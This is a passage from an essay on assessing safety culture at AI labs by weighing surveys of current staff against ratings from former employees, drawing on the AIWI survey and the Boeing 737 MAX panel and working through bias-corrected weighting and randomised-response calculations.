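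An earlier internal survey, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, asks for respondents' names, teams and start dates. Asking for names is harmless in a survey about how much of a person's work involves Claude, but in a safety-culture survey, everyone would know that the company could look up who had complained.

Some questionnaires that sound like staff surveys are answered by the companies. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asks labs who is responsible for their whistleblowing function and whether it can open an investigation without management's approval. A company's answer describes its procedure, but only staff could report whether they trust that procedure.

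Current employees also speak out together. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees across frontier labs signed a letter, which Fortune (2026) linked to growing concern about AI risk. Almost exactly as many people took Anthropic's survey, but a letter can't replace a survey because the signatures don't show how many employees read it and disagreed, or agreed but were afraid to sign.

### An anonymous survey of six labs

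The closest thing to an independent staff survey comes from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that works to protect AI employees who raise concerns. In 2026 it invited any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta to answer questions online. The core survey takes five minutes, with an optional ten-minute extension. The questions cover whether people know of concerns that somebody could raise, what stops them speaking up, how their lab evaluates concerns and which channels exist for disclosing them.

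AIWI developed the survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer, and respondents can scan a code to switch from a work device to a personal one. AIWI promised a report, but no results seem to be public yet.

Those subjects are central to safety culture, and the survey addresses several of the faults described above. Managers don't send it out, and respondents don't have to give their names. AIWI also promises not to "compare or rank companies" and tells staff that making their employer look better or worse will neither help nor hurt the company, which removes one motive for flattering answers. However, AIWI rates companies in a separate campaign on how openly they publish their whistleblowing policies, so a suspicious employee might not fully believe the promise.

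The same choices make the survey a poor basis for ranking labs. Anyone who hears about it may answer, so there is no list of invitees and no response rate. An invitation from a whistleblowing group is likely to attract people with something to report. And if many respondents leave the company question blank, even AIWI won't know which lab they are describing.

Anonymity makes it harder to check that respondents work at a lab. AIWI plans to include trivial questions that only insiders could answer, watch for inconsistent paths through the form, and remove contradictory responses. These checks are sensible, but AIWI promises "no metadata collection" on the survey page and then says further down that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. It presumably means timings and clicks rather than anything that identifies a person, but a nervous employee who reads both statements may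 leave without responding.

### What the Boeing review found

Aviation has a much fuller record of staff surveys used alongside other evidence. After the two 737 MAX crashes, the US Congress ordered an expert review of safety culture at Boeing. Its 24 members, who included people from NASA, universities and other aerospace companies, worked from March 2023 to February 2024. The results appeared in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. (The FAA is the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates Boeing, and an ODA lets a company's own employees carry out some approvals on the regulator's behalf.)

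The panel analysed seven surveys, some run by Boeing and some by two unions. It also read more than 4,000 pages of company documents and held over 250 interviews, each at least an hour long, with FAA employees and with Boeing staff ranging from line workers to a board member. It made 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

At Boeing, surveys and interviews agreed, and both conflicted with what senior managers had been saying. On the Snorre Alpha installation, by contrast, a culture survey was more positive than later investigations.

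Javier de Luis, an aerospace engineer on the panel, described this "disconnect" at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing, published as *FAA Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Expert Panel Report* (2025). He said staff were told that safety came first but saw that this was true only as long as they met production targets. Boeing's written policy promised to "make safety our top priority" until August 2023, when the company changed the wording to "safety is our foundation". The panel reported that it found no objective evidence in the documents, surveys or interviews of a commitment to safety that matched Boeing's description.

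Tracy Dillinger, a NASA psychologist on the panel, told the senators that 95 per cent of respondents to one survey did not know who the chief of safety was. Questions like that suit a staff survey because they have a right answer. Employees may give a rating of 4 instead of 2 out of fear or loyalty, but they can't name a chief of safety they have never heard of.

Nobody outside the panel can check how closely the surveys and interviews agreed. The report contains no survey scores, and the members' NDAs with Boeing and the FAA kept proprietary information out of it. The survey team sorted responses into positive and negative and relied mostly on qualitative analysis. De Luis told the Senate that the panel had no power to do a "statistically significant" review and that the reports of retaliation were anecdotes. Some readers may discount his judgement because his sister died in the second crash,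 but the panel reached its conclusions by consensus, without dissent.

The review also shows how hard it is to keep an employer from influencing what its staff say. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. Employees distrusted the anonymity of Speak Up, the company's online system for reporting concerns, and preferred to tell their managers. Some of those managers could end up investigating reports from staff whose pay they decided. After the 737 MAX blowout in January 2024, Speak Up reports rose by 500 per cent. De Luis had asked Boeing whether an increase in reports was good or bad and never got a clear answer.

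A company's own survey can still reveal problems. In May 2024 Boeing asked employees whether they agreed that "schedule pressures do not cause my team to lower our standards". Only 47 per cent answered favourably, according to documents that the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) obtained. Some of the other 53 per cent may have chosen a neutral answer rather than reporting that standards had slipped. Senator Tammy Duckworth cited a 2016 internal survey in which 39 per cent of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA reported undue pressure from the company.

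So staff under pressure do sometimes tell their employer that something is wrong. But the 2024 figure is public because a Senate inquiry had the power to demand documents. If labs can choose which surveys to release, the published ones will look better than the rest.

The panel advised Boeing to run regular culture surveys and bring in outside specialists. The FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) states that the agency agrees with all 53 recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone.

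### Combining two biased scores

Suppose researchers have both a survey of current staff and a panel of former employees for the same lab. They believe the survey makes the lab look too good and the panel judges it too harshly, and they put rough numbers on both beliefs.

| | Staff survey | Leavers' panel |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Standard error | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Assumed bias | 0.3 too high | 0.6 too low |
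| Uncertainty about the bias | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Corrected score | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Total uncertainty | 0.32 | 0.47 |

The standard error is how far chance alone would typically move the average. Here it is about what 100 survey replies and 16 panel raters would give if individual ratings typically differ from the average by one point. The total uncertainty combines it with the uncertainty about the bias:

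survey: √(0.10² + 0.30²) = 0.32

panel: √(0.25² + 0.40²) = 0.47

The researchers then weight each corrected score by one divided by its total uncertainty squared, so that the less certain score counts for less. The weights are 10 for the survey and 4.49 for the panel:

combined score = (10 × 3.6 + 4.49 × 3.3) / 14.49 = 3.51

uncertainty = 1 / √14.49 = 0.26

Extra replies don't reduce shared bias, so increasing the survey from 100 replies to 1,000 would lower its total uncertainty only from 0.32 to 0.30. If a researcher ignored this bias and weighted the raw averages by their standard errors alone, the survey would get 86 per cent of the weight and the combined result would be 3.73, with an apparent uncertainty of only 0.09. Leaving out the bias makes the result higher and makes it look nearly three times as precise.

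People who trust former employees might object to raising their scores by 0.6. If the panel's bias is instead assumed to be zero, give or take 0.4, and the survey correction is kept, the combined score is 3.32. If the researchers were certain that the panel had no bias, it would be 3.05.

The bias figures are judgements, since nobody has measured either bias at an AI lab, and the uncertainty of 0.26 is only as reliable as the guesses of 0.3 and 0.4 behind it. The method also assumes that the two errors are unrelated. If current and former staff share an outlook, perhaps because the lab hired people who were already worried about AI, both scores could be too low and the true uncertainty would be larger.

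The assumed biases add up to a gap of 0.9 points between former and current employees. This is plausible but on the high side compared with the gaps found in other industries, which were 0.85 stars on Glassdoor before the NDA laws and 0.38 among large German employers.

The size of the gap doesn't determine how much of it comes from each group's bias. If the survey is 0.6 too high and the panel 0.3 too low, the biases still add up to 0.9, but the combined score falls to 3.21. If the survey is only 0.1 too high and the panel 0.8 too low, it rises to 3.71. Researchers who agree on all the data could therefore differ by half a point on the combined score, depending on which group they trust more.

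Researchers could collect data to replace each guess. To measure the survey's non-response error, they could follow up with a random sample of the staff who didn't reply and compare their answers with those of the staff who did. To measure some of the effect of fear, they could send half the staff a survey run by the company and the other half an identical one run by an outside body. The bias of the former-employee panel is harder to measure, and the best way is to survey the same people before and after they leave.

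### Reading agreement and disagreement

Current staff will usually score a lab higher than former employees do, so finding that gap is not very informative. Either group's score is more informative when it is surprising given that group's likely bias.

Low scores from both groups are strong evidence of a poor safety culture. Current staff have reasons to rate their lab generously, so former employees' harshness can't explain low scores from current staff. The lab may instead have recruited unusually worried people, who would have given any company low scores. Asking both groups to score the same fictional cases would help to test this.

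When both groups score a lab highly, the former employees' scores are stronger evidence because they have less reason to flatter the lab. However, a non-disparagement agreement or a large shareholding could also lead former employees to give high scores. Researchers should check how many of them chose "cannot answer" before concluding that the lab has a good safety culture.

The least expected combination is a low score from current staff and a high one from former employees. The natural reading is that the safety culture has got worse since the former employees left, and a good check is whether the most recent leavers are the least positive. Former employees might also be protecting the value of their shares, or remembering a smaller and friendlier company. Or the survey might have taken place during a dispute about something else, such as pay, which would have lowered current staff's scores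 for everything.

### When staff are content and leavers are not

The most likely pattern is that current staff rate their lab's safety culture high in surveys and former employees rate it low. This pattern has at least four explanations, which can all be partly true.

Former employees and current staff may both be right about different periods if the lab has improved since the former employees left. A survey can test this by asking current staff who were there at the time to rate the same dated period that the former employees rated. If former employees gave early 2025 a 2.7, and long-serving staff give it a 2.9 but rate the present at 3.9, the lab has probably improved. If long-serving staff give early 2025 a 3.8, improvement can't explain the gap. Answers recorded at the time are preferable to recollections, because people enjoy believing that their workplace has got better.

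Average scores may rise from one staff survey to the next because worried people have left. Researchers can test this by comparing the scores of people who answered both surveys. If the average for all staff rose from 3.3 to 3.6 but the people who answered both averaged 3.6 each time, departures or new arrivals account for the whole rise.

*Staff are afraid to be frank.* A technique called randomised response can estimate how much people are hiding. Each person privately tosses a coin before answering a question such as "Have you kept a serious safety concern to yourself this year?" Those who get heads answer yes whatever the truth, and those who get tails answer honestly. No single yes can then incriminate anybody, but the total is still informative:

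share answering yes = 0.5 + 0.5 × true share

If 65 per cent answer yes, the true share is 30 per cent. If only 12 per cent had said yes when asked directly, the 18-point difference would be a rough measure of fear. The method needs many people because half the answers are noise. With 400 respondents, the 30 per cent estimate would have a standard error of about 5 points, roughly twice that of a direct question answered honestly. Some people also refuse to answer yes even when the coin toss requires it, which makes the estimate too low.

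Former employees may give their lab low scores because they hold a grudge. If so, people who left in a dispute should give lower scores than people who left for unrelated reasons, such as a partner's new job in another city. If both groups give low scores, a grudge is an unlikely explanation.

### Asking the same people before and after they leave

All four tests work better if researchers have ratings from the same people before and after they left. In a lab of 1,000 that loses 5 per cent of its staff every six months, about 50 people would leave between two surveys held six months apart, and perhaps 30 of them would answer both. Suppose ten of those 30 left in a dispute and the other 20 did not.

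| Group | Score before | Score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who stayed | 3.9 | 3.8 | −0.1 |
| 20 who left without a dispute | 3.4 | 3.0 | −0.4 |
| 10 who left in a dispute | 3.1 | 2.1 | −1.0 |

The 30 leavers average 3.3 before leaving and 2.7 after. By the second survey, they are 1.1 points below the people who stayed. Of that gap, 0.6 already existed while everyone worked at the lab, so more than half of it comes from critical people being more likely to leave. The other 0.5 appeared when they left.

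Ratings from people who left without a dispute dropped 0.3 more than ratings from those who stayed. The people who left had no particular grudge, so the most likely reason is that they felt freer to speak. If current staff are holding back by the same amount, the survey's 3.8 is about 0.3 too high. The weighting calculation could use a measurement like this instead of a guess for the survey.

Ratings from people who left in a dispute dropped a further 0.6. That may be resentment, or they may have had more to be frank about. If it is all resentment, it lowers the panel's average by only 0.2, because it affects a third of the raters. The weighting calculation raised that average by 0.6. To justify the other 0.4, a researcher would have to argue that the leavers' opinions were already too harsh while they worked at the lab, and nobody can tell from these figures whether they were.

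Thirty people are not enough to be sure of any of this. If individual changes typically vary by 0.9 points, the extra drop of 0.6 among those in a dispute has a standard error of about 0.35 and could easily be due to chance. Researchers would need to pool data from several labs or several years.

A person's score may also fall because of something that happened between the two surveys, rather than because they became franker or more resentful. For example, they may have quit because managers overrode a test in the month after the first survey. The second questionnaire should therefore ask again about the period the first one covered, as well as about the person's last months at the lab.

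Following individuals also reduces their anonymity, because someone has to match each person's two answers. An outside body could hold the key linking names to answers and promise never to share it with the lab. Or respondents could enter a private code both times, built from details only they know, such as the last letters of a grandparent's name and a childhood street. The study will lose some people who enter the code differently the second time, but that is probably better than asking for names.

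### Rules for using both sources

A specific claim from a former employee should lead to an investigation regardless of the survey results. If a former employee says that managers overrode a failed safety test in March, and gives enough detail to check, a survey average of 4.5 is not a reason to dismiss the claim, because most current staff never saw the test. The investigator should ask for the test record and the messages about the launch, and shouldn't wait for a second witness if the possible harm is serious.

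Statements about a lab's level, or its rank among other labs, should rest on both former employees' ratings and surveys of current staff. The combined score of 3.51 had an uncertainty of 0.26. If two labs each have that much uncertainty, the difference between them has an uncertainty of about 0.37, so they should be at least 0.7 points apart to rank one above the other with much confidence. A smaller difference would be enough if the biases were the same at both labs, but that is unlikely. If current and former staff independently put the labs in the same order, that supports the ranking.

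Some labs will refuse to let outsiders survey their staff. Researchers should then publish the former employees' ratings on their own, state that the lab refused, and leave the lab out of any ranking. Otherwise a lab could escape scrutiny by refusing the survey and then pointing out that former employees are biased.

When the two sources differ by much more than their likely biases can explain, researchers should report the gap instead of averaging the scores. In the worked example, the corrected scores were 3.6 and 3.3. The uncertainty of the difference is √(0.32² + 0.47²), or 0.57, which is larger than the gap of 0.3, so combining the scores is reasonable.

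Suppose a second lab gets 4.2 from the survey and 1.8 from the panel, with the same biases and uncertainties. The corrected scores are 3.9 and 2.4, a difference of 1.5, which is more than two and a half times the uncertainty. The same formula would give this lab a combined score of 3.43, so close to the first lab's 3.51 that a reader who saw only the combined scores would think the labs were much alike. But at the second lab, either something changed when the former employees left, or one of the groups is badly wrong about how the company handles risk. Researchers should publish both scores, without a combined one, and say which explanations they have tested.
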